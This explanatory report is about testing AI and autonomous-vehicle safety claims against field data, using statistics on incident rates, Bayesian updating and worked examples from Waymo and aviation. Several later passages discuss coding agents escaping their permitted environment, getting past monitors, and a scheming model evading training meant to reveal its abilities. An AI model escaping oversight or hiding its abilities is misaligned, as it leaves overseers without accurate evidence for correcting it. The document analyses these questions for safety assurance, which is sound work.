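1. The SPIs cover enough of the safety case, including all incidents and near misses at the level of the whole vehicle, and the leading ones give enough warning.
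2. The company collects violations reliably and finds their causes in time.
3. It then responds adequately, by revising the safety case, updating the software or restricting operations. A restriction might mean lower speeds, fewer permitted areas or, at the extreme, grounding the fleet.

Ratiu and colleagues then consider how their own argument could fail. A vehicle on open roads may be too complex for any set of indicators to cover. Warnings may leave too little time to respond, or the response may not work. They propose "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures by monitoring the indicators themselves. One detects losses that occur without any earlier violation lower down in the safety case. Another detects new violations that arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones, which suggests that the team can't keep up. A third checks whether violations of an SPI continue after the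 company has responded to them. They present the scheme as initial work and have not yet validated it.

UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the product each measurement belongs to. This limits what a good safety record can prove. If a developer replaces the driving software, the kilometres driven before the update are evidence about the old software, and the developer has to collect some of that evidence again for the new version.

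### Changing confidence as data arrive

Treating every SPI as simply true or false throws away information. Denney and Pai instead use field measurements to recalculate the risk. Their aircraft finds its position on the runway with a neural network. If the runway markings are obscured, a safeguard should disengage the network. In their invented figures, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests before release, so their first estimate of its reliability is 75%. They set a threshold of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations. (By their own reasoning it should be slightly stricter. They want a success rate of at least 83%, and eight out of ten is only 80%.)

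After release, the operators let the aircraft drift further off line before the safeguard acts, in order to get more traffic through the runway. Judged by the original requirement, it now fails in four of ten operations. Denney and Pai combine the old results with the new ones by Bayes' theorem, which here amounts to adding up the counts:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The four failures also suggest that the markings are obscured more often than the safety case assumed. With both changes, the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

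Four failures is twice the permitted number, so the claim about the safeguard is false. Yet the overall risk stays in the "low" category, and Denney and Pai conclude that the operators' change may be acceptable. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 in 10,000, fifteen times the approved baseline. The aircraft then breaches its safety target even if it has never left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which people relax one precaution after another and don't notice the growing risk because there are no accidents.

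The 71% figure comes from pooling 32 tests of the original safeguard with ten operations of the relaxed one, which makes sense only if the two are essentially the same system. If the change caused the failures, the earlier successes are poor evidence about the relaxed safeguard's reliability, and the estimate from the field data alone is 60%.

Pooling can also make confidence slow to fall. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) start with a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. Pooling ten new observations with these results, half of them failures, would lower the rate only to 95.5%. Their method raises confidence gradually while nothing goes wrong, but any violation immediately shifts some belief in the claim to disbelief. In a simulation of roadworks, confidence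 dropped when the detector missed cones and then recovered slowly.

This is a reasonable way to get an engineer's attention. But Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating, so their measure of confidence is harder to interpret as a probability. A company that uses it to decide when to withdraw a vehicle would still have to explain why it chose its threshold rather than a slightly lower one.

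### Indicators for an AI system's cyber claims

In Goemans and colleagues' argument about cyber risk, indicators can test the assumptions that connect pre-release scores to real-world risk, but not the scores themselves. They are also useful for testing claims about safeguards. The table gives five examples, all with thresholds invented for illustration.

| Claim | Metric | Illustrative threshold |
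|---|---|---|
| A system under test has no route to the live internet. | Confirmed connections from the test environment to outside computers | None |
| Monitoring catches nearly all forbidden actions. | Share of planted violations that it catches | At least 95% of 200 a month |
| Serious cyber misuse is rare. | Confirmed cases per million active accounts | No more than 5 a quarter |
| Staff stop misuse soon after they detect it. | Hours from detection to blocking | No more than 24 in any case |
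| The risk models cover every type of attack that occurs. | Incidents that fit none of the risk models | None |

One confirmed connection refutes the claim that the test environment has no internet access. A count of zero is weaker evidence in the claim's favor, because someone who misconfigured the network may also have misconfigured the logs. If staff regularly try to reach the internet from inside and fail, the evidence is stronger, but they will try only the routes they can think of.

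Planted violations have a similar weakness. Staff insert 200 forbidden actions into the system's records, and monitoring has to catch at least 190, or 95%. Real violations may not resemble the ones staff expect and plant. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the system misbehaves. If it attempts 1,000 forbidden actions in a month, monitoring that catches 95% of them will miss 50.

The misuse rate depends on the number of accounts. With 40 confirmed cases among five million accounts, the rate is eight per million and the claim is false. If five million more people sign up and no new cases are confirmed, the rate falls to four per million and the claim becomes true, although the harm from the 40 cases is unchanged. A limit on the total number of cases would help, but the developer could still confirm fewer cases by investigating fewer.

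Time to blocking has the opposite bias, because it ignores everything before detection. If an attacker goes unnoticed for six weeks but loses access an hour after staff spot him, the response counts as a success. Investigators could instead measure from the attacker's first harmful request, but they would often have to reconstruct when that was.

Incidents outside the risk models are the most direct test of the side-claim that the list of risks is complete. The test's weakness is that someone has to sort the incidents, and if "malware" is on the list, a developer can probably fit many new attacks under it. Someone outside the company could sort them against a list fixed before release. Even then, no developer can expect a complete list, so it might be better to claim that incidents outside the list will be rare and to set a limit on how many are acceptable.

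### Who sets the threshold

In aviation, regulators and the approval process generally set the acceptable level of risk, and Denney and Pai take that target as given. A frontier AI developer usually has no such target. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that after each update a developer should show that its SPIs remain within bounds declared in advance. It also warns that developers and regulators often set several thresholds, which may be incomplete or conflict with one another. Declaring the bounds in advance at least prevents the developer from choosing a limit just above the latest reading.

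Some published commitments provide for monitoring but set no threshold, so the resulting metrics cannot falsify a claim. Google DeepMind's safety framework says that the company may update its safety cases and mitigations "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this commitment but asks what would make an update necessary, and gives the company 23% for its plans to monitor whether safeguards remain adequate.

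A badly chosen threshold can be worse than none. In the roadworks simulation, a camera frame counts as a violation only if the detector misses at least half the cones within range. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would therefore never produce a violation, and confidence in a claim based on a 95.7% success rate would keep growing while the true rate was 60%. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends heavily on well-chosen thresholds.

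### Metrics that become targets

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to avoid crossing it, and they can do so without reducing the risk. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, from a magazine for health and safety professionals, describes how companies misclassify the severity of injuries and fail to report some of them. It calls injury figures unsuitable for setting managers' incentives. H2tools describes an industrial facility that tracked overdue maintenance but had not identified all the maintenance tasks that mattered for safety, so the tasks it had missed could not show up as overdue.

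An AI developer could make all its cyber indicators look better in similar ways, by planting easier violations or waiting longer before declaring a detection. Outside auditors can look for this, and measurements from people with no stake in the result are harder to manipulate. Neither helps much if the metric was a poor proxy for the claim.

### Claims with no usable metric

Some claims are about events too rare to test by counting them. The United States has about one road death for every 74 million miles driven, and when Koopman and Widen wrote in early 2024, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. No company could have shown from its own record that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. A claim that an AI system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster is much harder to test this way. The developer can measure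 near misses instead, but then it needs a separate argument about how near misses relate to disasters.

Other claims are about what would happen in circumstances that don't arise in ordinary use. People use an AI system with its safeguards on, so a clean record does little to support an inability argument. Claims about uplift have a similar problem, because no log records what an attacker would have achieved without the system. Controlled experiments can provide some evidence on both points that incident counts mostly can't.

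### In-service monitoring on public roads

Governments are now writing this approach into law. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, which require continuous monitoring of performance after release (AFP, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Vehicles must also drive at least as well as a competent human (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the forum's March minutes on the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026).

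It is too early to judge the results. AFP reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters still listed the practical implementation of in-service monitoring as unfinished in May 2026. The Waymo case is more useful evidence of how field data affect a safety claim, although it arose under the American system of recalls and defect investigations.

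The evidence of these incidents came from outside Waymo. An Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a school bus in September 2025, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that cameras on school buses recorded the violations in Austin. Waymo's cars had cameras too, but a system that wrongly treats moving out of a bus's way as correct may not log the manoeuvre as a mistake. Given how far the fleet had driven, the regulator considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

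Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but violations continued. Austin had documented 23 by late January, and the regulator later opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Ratiu and colleagues' third monitor would detect this situation, in which violations continue after a company has responded to one.

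The monitoring therefore let outsiders see that a claimed repair might have failed, but it did not settle whether the cars were better than human drivers. Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States, but the 23 violations came from a single district that had cameras on its buses, so dividing the violations by the encounters would make the failure rate look far too low. It is also unclear how well human drivers do. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin in January, it was one of six vehicles that did, so it may have been no worse than the traffic around it.

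Waymo later said it had received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and any school holidays in that period would have meant fewer buses on the road. To test whether the repair worked, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met after the update and how many of those they passed.

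## How much a number of incidents, or none, shows

A regulator that knows how many incidents occurred, and over how much use, still has to decide how many are too many. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, causes no more than one serious incident per million tasks. The agent then causes two in its first million tasks. That is twice the claimed rate, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a system that averages one incident per million tasks will sometimes cause two and sometimes none.

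### Testing a claimed rate

If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* of them:

P(*k*) = λ*ᵏ* e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here λ is the number of incidents we would expect if the claim were true, which is one for the first million tasks. Adding up the probabilities gives the middle column of this table. The last column gives the same sums for an agent five times as dangerous as the developer claims.

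| Incidents in the first million tasks | Probability if the true rate is one per million | Probability if it is five per million |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 99% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 96% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 88% |
| At least 4 | 2% | 73% |

Statisticians commonly reject a claim if a result at least as bad as the observed one would have a probability below 5% were the claim true. Three incidents don't quite meet this standard, so rejecting the claim takes a fourth. The test is less reliable at detecting false claims than at accepting true ones, and the agent that is five times too dangerous would still pass it 27% of the time.

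With more use, the test can detect smaller differences between the actual and claimed incident rates. After ten million tasks, the claim predicts ten incidents, and 16 are enough to reject it. The observed rate then has to be only 1.6 times the claimed rate, rather than four times. But by then people have been exposed to the agent's risks for ten times as long.

Repeating the test raises the chance that a true claim fails at least once. If a regulator applies the four-incident rule to each new million tasks, that chance is about 32% over 20 million tasks. Pooling the results or using a stricter threshold each time would reduce it.

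The test also starts by assuming that the claim is true, whereas reviewers of a safety case start by presuming that the system is unsafe. The developer therefore has to produce a record that would be unlikely if the rate were above one per million. A million tasks without an incident would not be enough, since an agent just over the limit would have no incidents in a million tasks about 37% of the time. The developer needs three million tasks with no incidents, or about 4.7 million with one. After the first million tasks, then, zero to three incidents would neither refute the claim nor establish it, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

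These figures all rely on the incidents being independent, which is doubtful when every copy of the agent runs the same model. A single flaw might cause four incidents in an afternoon. Those four would provide much less evidence about how often new flaws appear than four unrelated incidents would, but more evidence about how much damage one flaw can do before anyone stops it. Investigators should probably count causes as well as incidents.

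### What a clean record shows

When keyhole surgery was spreading in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that this did not mean the risk was zero. They recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim a death rate below 1%, but not below 0.5%.

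The formula gives the highest probability *p* at which a clean record would not be surprising. The chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above this limit, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

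AI systems can accumulate trials quickly, so the rule is more useful for them than for surgeons. After 300 million conversations without a particular kind of incident, a developer could claim a rate below one in 100 million. But if people have a billion conversations with the system each year, that limit still allows ten incidents a year.

The rule requires far more testing than anyone can do when failures are very rare. The standard example is civil aviation, which requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long engineers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies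 running at once. They add that one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate, so the real test would take longer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their model, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

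*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must already have seen a billion hours without one. Anyone who is confident of reaching a billion hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have been almost as confident before the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini then ask whether other evidence, such as a developer's record with previous products, could supply that earlier confidence. If *n* products built by the same method all met the requirement, and we know nothing else about the method, the probability that the next one will do so is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose five previous models were all safe, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure depends on the new model resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of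 how similar two pieces of software are.

Repairing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure less than quadrupled between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. A developer who patches an agent after an incident therefore can't simply leave that incident out of the agent's record.

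These arguments limit what testing can show before release, but they don't rule out very reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, as shown by operating many copies. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that readers credited them with a fixed numerical limit they had never proposed. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. For example, faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are trustworthy.

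AI developers are in much the same position when they run millions of simulated tasks. They can show a very low failure rate in the simulation, but their claim about the real world then depends on a side-claim that the simulation is realistic. This kind of evidence can't support the most ambitious claims. To support a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years of deployment by the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of deployment without a catastrophe.

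### Incidents that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that someone notices every incident. Suppose instead that the coding agent causes five incidents per million tasks, and that its developer notices only a fifth of them. On average the developer will notice one per million tasks, which is the rate it claims, and there is a 37% chance that it will notice none in the first million. More data won't expose the error, because after a billion tasks the recorded rate will be very close to one per million and the claim will look true.

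If the developer knows the probability of detecting an incident, it can correct for missed incidents. When only a fifth of incidents are detected, the upper limit on the incident rate from a clean record rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*. The developer can roughly estimate the probability of detection by planting violations and counting how many are caught.

Another method is to have two teams search the same records independently. Suppose the first finds 30 incidents, the second finds 20, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found a third of the first team's incidents, so it presumably found about a third of all incidents, which suggests a total of 60. The teams have found 40 between them, leaving about 20 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones.

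A developer's own search can miss incidents. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic's first scan for incidents involving its models missed one of the four now known. The scan therefore found at most 75% of the incidents, since later searches may also have missed some.

Studies of public incidents suggest that automatic monitoring often fails to raise the alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) finds that in 19 of 36 verifiable incidents no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), internal monitoring detected only 24 of 480 incidents, or 5%. This figure probably understates what monitoring catches, because a company that finds and contains an incident may never disclose it. The collection in *Evaluation Blindness* is also skewed towards incidents with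 documented harm.

No single organisation can detect every incident. A bank may notice a fraud without knowing that an AI system was involved, while the developer has a record of the conversation but doesn't know that a fraud followed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore calls for monitoring by many organisations, and treats automated detection as necessary but not sufficient.

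Public databases draw on more sources, but it is hard to turn their counts into rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. If reports double in a year, any of these could be the reason. OpenAI likewise warns that its own incident reports do not show how often incidents happen. Self-driving cars are an exception. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* because reporting is mandatory and the distance driven is a reliable measure of exposure.

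### Updating a belief after an incident

A test with a 5% threshold gives only two answers, and it takes no account of what people already knew. Bayes' theorem deals with both problems by calculating how far an incident should change someone's belief. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a developer's claim about its safeguards is true. She thinks that a certain kind of incident has a 2% chance of happening this year if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Then the incident happens. Her new belief in the claim should be

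(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.019 / 0.039 ≈ 49%

One incident has lowered her confidence in the claim from 95% to about 50%. A colleague also starts at 95% and agrees that the incident had a 2% chance of happening if the claim were true, but he thinks it had only a 5% chance if the claim were false. His confidence falls to about 88%. Their results differ only because they disagree about how likely the incident would be if the claim were false.

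When people disagree about whether an incident counts against a safety case, they often disagree about these two probabilities, which statisticians call likelihoods. Only their ratio affects how strongly the incident counts against the claim. The first reviewer thinks the incident is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it's true, and her colleague thinks it's two and a half times as likely.

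The reviewers may disagree partly because they mean different things by "false". If the developer claims that a safeguard stops 99% of attacks, the claim is false whether the safeguard stops 98% or none. At 98%, successful attacks are only twice as common as claimed, so one successful attack is weak evidence against the claim. The first reviewer may be thinking of a useless safeguard, and her colleague of one slightly worse than claimed. They could settle this by replacing "false" with several possible percentages of attacks stopped and giving each a probability.

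The details of an incident can also change the ratio. If the logs show that an attacker tried 10,000 times before getting through, the incident looks like something a good safeguard would occasionally allow. Success on the first attempt is much stronger evidence of a bad safeguard. This is a reason to investigate incidents instead of just counting them.

After an incident, people can too easily choose likelihoods that suit them. The developer decides that it could have happened to any developer, and a critic that it was bound to happen. Writing the likelihoods into the safety case beforehand would stop either side from adjusting them afterwards, though it would not make them correct.

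The same method shows that a year without incidents is only weak evidence. If no incident had happened, the first reviewer's belief would have risen from 95% to about 97%, and her colleague's would hardly have changed. After an incident has reduced her belief to 49%, she needs six years without another to return to almost 95%, assuming the system stays the same. A second, unrelated incident would reduce her belief from 49% to less than 5%.

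### When nobody agrees on the starting point

The reviewer began at 95%. A sceptic who accepts her likelihoods but starts at 50% ends up below 5% after the first incident. Such differences would fade with enough data, but there is seldom enough about serious incidents.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for reaching a conclusion when people can agree on only part of a starting belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method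 uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

If the car has driven *n* miles without a death, the worst case has just two possibilities. With probability θ, here 90%, the car only just meets its goal of ε deaths per mile. Otherwise it is barely worse than the limit *p* that the company wants to claim, because a car that narrowly misses the limit is the hardest kind to expose by driving. Confidence that the car meets the limit is then approximately

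θ*e*^(−ε*n*) / (θ*e*^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)*e*^(−*pn*))

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the American death rate for 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. The difference comes entirely from her earlier confidence that the car meets its goal. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident of that needs 476 million miles.

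A single death can sharply increase the mileage needed to support a claim. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the company claims a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles and one death occurs. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence then takes 1.15 billion miles under a common neutral starting belief, which treats all rates as equally likely, and 3.88 billion under the conservative method. After a death, the conservative method's worst case is that a car meeting its goal would be so safe that a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet its goal.

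The method also shows how much more driving a software update can require. Suppose the company installs new software after the original car has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did. Zhao and colleagues admit that this looks paradoxical. They explain that the assessor had strong reasons to think the original met its goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse.

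A conservative method can still be too optimistic if the incident records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. If the records say only that a mistake happened, an assessor using the conservative method may conclude that she needs only a modest amount of further driving to restore her confidence. If she knows which kind of mistake it was, she may need vastly more. In one of their models, no amount of later success restores 95% confidence after a single mistake. The assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with a good monitor never making that kind of mistake, so in the worst case one example rules out every good monitor.

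Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens when results may not be independent. Confidence rises at first as the monitor keeps working without a mistake, but it eventually falls, because a very long run without mistakes may only mean that conditions have been easy. An AI developer could have the same problem if its customers used an agent for months on routine work and then gave it something unfamiliar.

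Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue against deliberate pessimism. They think it is "better to be candid than conservative", using all the available information, because cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later. For instance, a regulator comparing two systems could prefer the more dangerous one if the other's risk had been exaggerated more. But candour helps only if the starting beliefs have some basis. The 90% in the driving example could come from a simple backup system that engineers had checked thoroughly. Frontier AI developers rarely have anything comparable, so they will often need more evidence under this method than under the rule of three.

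### Confidence in the whole argument

A developer can estimate a rate correctly from its data and still be wrong to rely on the estimate, for example because the tests measured the wrong thing. Confidence in the argument is therefore separate from any probability stated in the claim. When that probability is tiny, the chance that the argument is wrong matters much more than the probability itself.

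Suppose a safety case claims that the yearly probability of catastrophe is one in ten million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the probability might be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the claimed figure to one in a billion would make practically no difference. An incident that lowers the reviewers' confidence to 80% would quadruple the overall probability without contradicting the claim. Littlewood and Strigini came to think that engineers should always state a claim together with their confidence in it, and said in 2011 that this would be the main change if they rewrote their original paper.

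Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a safety case, the seven-day shutdown claim. They count seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that connects the three steps. Multiplying invented confidences of between 60% and 90% for these components gives only 17% for the claim. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for frontier AI. The full case would have more components, and an argument with 100 of them at 99.3% each would have an overall confidence of about 50%.

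Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent, and Barrett and colleagues warn that they may not be. The same staff and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so if one works, the others probably do too. In the extreme case that all seven components either work or fail together, 95% for each would be enough for 95% overall. Their second method adds up the components' probabilities of failure and subtracts the total from 100%. It gives almost the same requirement, 99.3% for each component. This method works even if the components aren't independent, because the probability that at least one fails can never be greater than the sum of their individual probabilities of failure, though Barrett and colleagues say that it also assumes independence.

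They also have reservations about the calculation's structure. It treats every component as essential, so a developer who breaks an argument into more steps gets a lower score, even if the result is more careful. Two separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence if they didn't share weaknesses, but the fragment has no such pairs. Assurance 2.0, the approach that Barrett and colleagues follow, lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to allow for this, which makes the figures more subjective.

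The calculation is probably more useful for tracing the effect of an incident than for producing an absolute figure. If confidence in each of the seven components is 99.3% and a failed drill reduces it to 70% for one of them, confidence in the seven-day claim falls from 95% to about 67%. Work on the other six components can raise that figure to at most 70%.

AI companies have published little that would let anyone do such sums. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on risks. They also criticise all five for neglecting false negatives, tests that fail to detect a dangerous ability. The three believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, and they suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would look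 bad. They want developers to publish a figure even if it is a guess. Such a figure may look more rigorous than it is, as Goemans and colleagues feared, but people can compare it with later incidents.

### Near misses as evidence about catastrophes

The nuclear industry has run reactors long enough for people to compare predicted accident rates with real accidents. Collecting the same kind of data for AI would require catastrophes to happen, and a claim that only a catastrophe could test would be useless for preventing one. The evidence has to come from near misses and other precursors, which are events that would have to happen before a catastrophe could.

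Counting precursors is less informative than it seems. Suppose an agent gets outside its permitted environment 60 times in a year, and none of these escapes leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that an escape leads to one could be as high as 3/60, or 5%. At 60 escapes a year, that allows up to three catastrophes a year. But the rule gives the same limit from the year without a catastrophe alone, so counting the escapes adds nothing.

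They become useful when there is separate evidence about the steps between an escape and a disaster. Say that monitoring caught 58 of the 60 escapes, and that in drills staff fail to stop an uncaught agent one time in 100. The expected number of disasters is then

60 × (2/60) × (1/100) = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. This is a far stronger result than three a year, although it's still nowhere near one in ten million.

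The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent that avoids the monitor might do so because it is unusually capable, which would also make it harder for staff to stop. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several independently written programs so that one can correct another's mistakes. Experiments showed that this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. An input that makes one program fail is probably a difficult one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

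The calculation also assumes that every route to disaster passes through the precursor. If an agent could do catastrophic damage without leaving its permitted environment, a year with no escapes would be no evidence about that danger. The recorded escapes may also differ from the ones that would matter, and sixty accidental escapes are poor evidence about a deliberate one.

A change in the number of precursors is especially hard to interpret. Companies testing self-driving cars record how often a human driver takes over, and the rate tends to fall as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating this trend can help a company plan its work but is not a suitable basis for a safety claim. For one thing, takeovers might become rarer because drivers trust the software more. Similarly, recorded escapes could fall because an agent behaves better or because the monitoring has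 got worse.

Precursors are better at revealing mistakes in a safety case than at proving it right. If the case says that the agent can't leave its environment, the first escape refutes that sub-claim, whatever the chance of a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues point to the petroleum industry, where organisations investigate near misses partly to document risks they hadn't recognised and must then deal with. Such an incident can expose a missing risk model even if it is useless for estimating a rate.

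Investigators need to know about a barrier's successes as well as its failures to estimate how reliable it is. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting system for AI incidents would count the cases that developers contained. If agents got past a monitor in four of ten attempts, the monitor is nearly useless, but four of 10,000 would be a good result. Readers can't tell which rate is the true one from a public record that lists only the four escapes.

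## Tracing an incident to the claim it contradicts

After counting incidents, investigators still have to work out which statement in the safety case each one contradicts. This can be difficult because a prediction usually depends on several statements.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the problem in 1906. He argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions, for instance about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to human knowledge as a whole, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

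Nineteenth-century astronomers twice saw a planet stray from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and had to work out whether the theory or another assumption was wrong. When Uranus strayed, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it was never found. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

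### One claim and three side-claims

Suppose a college gives its first-year students a coding agent. The developer claims that the agent can't break into a company's network for a user with no hacking skills. The college therefore predicts that its logs will never show the agent doing so. The prediction also needs three side-claims:

- The college's agent is the version that the developer tested, with the same tools.
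- None of the students has hacking skills.
- The logs correctly distinguish the agent's actions from the students'.

The logs then show the agent breaking into a company's network, so at least one of the four statements is false. The four statements have 16 possible combinations of true and false, and the incident rules out only the one in which all four are true. The developer's claim is still true in seven of the other 15.

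Logic can't narrow this down any further, but people usually trust some statements more than others. Say that the college was 95% confident in the developer's claim, 90% in the version, 70% in the students' lack of skill and 90% in the logs. If the statements are independent, and any false one would have led to such a log entry, the probability that a particular statement is false is now

(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90)

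where *p* is the earlier confidence in it. This gives 65% for the side-claim about the students, 22% each for those about the version and the logs, and 11% for the developer's claim. The figures add up to more than 100% because several statements could be false. The college should look into the student first. If she has no hacking skills, and the version and logs also check out, only the developer's claim is left, and it is false.

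The calculation is crude, since a skilled student might never have tried to hack anything. It also favours existing beliefs. A developer that was 99.9% sure of its own claim would hardly doubt the claim after one incident, so the probabilities can guide where to look but can't replace the investigation.

### Starting from a list of doubts

The college could list its suspects only because someone had written down the side-claims. Eliminative argumentation is a way of building a safety case that produces such a list. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, uses the principle that confidence in a claim grows as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. In Goodenough's outline, an eliminative argument identifies every source of doubt and shows why certain doubts no longer apply.

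One doubt in the college's case might be that a student had worked as a security tester. The college dismissed this doubt because all the students said on a form that they had no such experience. After the break-in, investigators can check whether the reason for dismissing each doubt still holds. If the student lied on the form, they have found the mistake, but if the incident matches none of the doubts, the college's list of doubts was incomplete.

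*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how the writers of a safety case can develop a doubt into a small argument of its own, which either confirms or refutes the doubt. An incident may later supply the evidence they lacked when they dismissed it.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of eight possible flaws in Goemans and colleagues' argument that a system is incapable of serious cyber misuse. They asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, for estimates over several rounds, showing them a summary of the previous answers each time. The estimates ranged from 19%, for the possibility that a scheming model would get past the extra training meant to reveal its abilities, to 73%, for the possibility that attackers' own data would undermine the evaluation.

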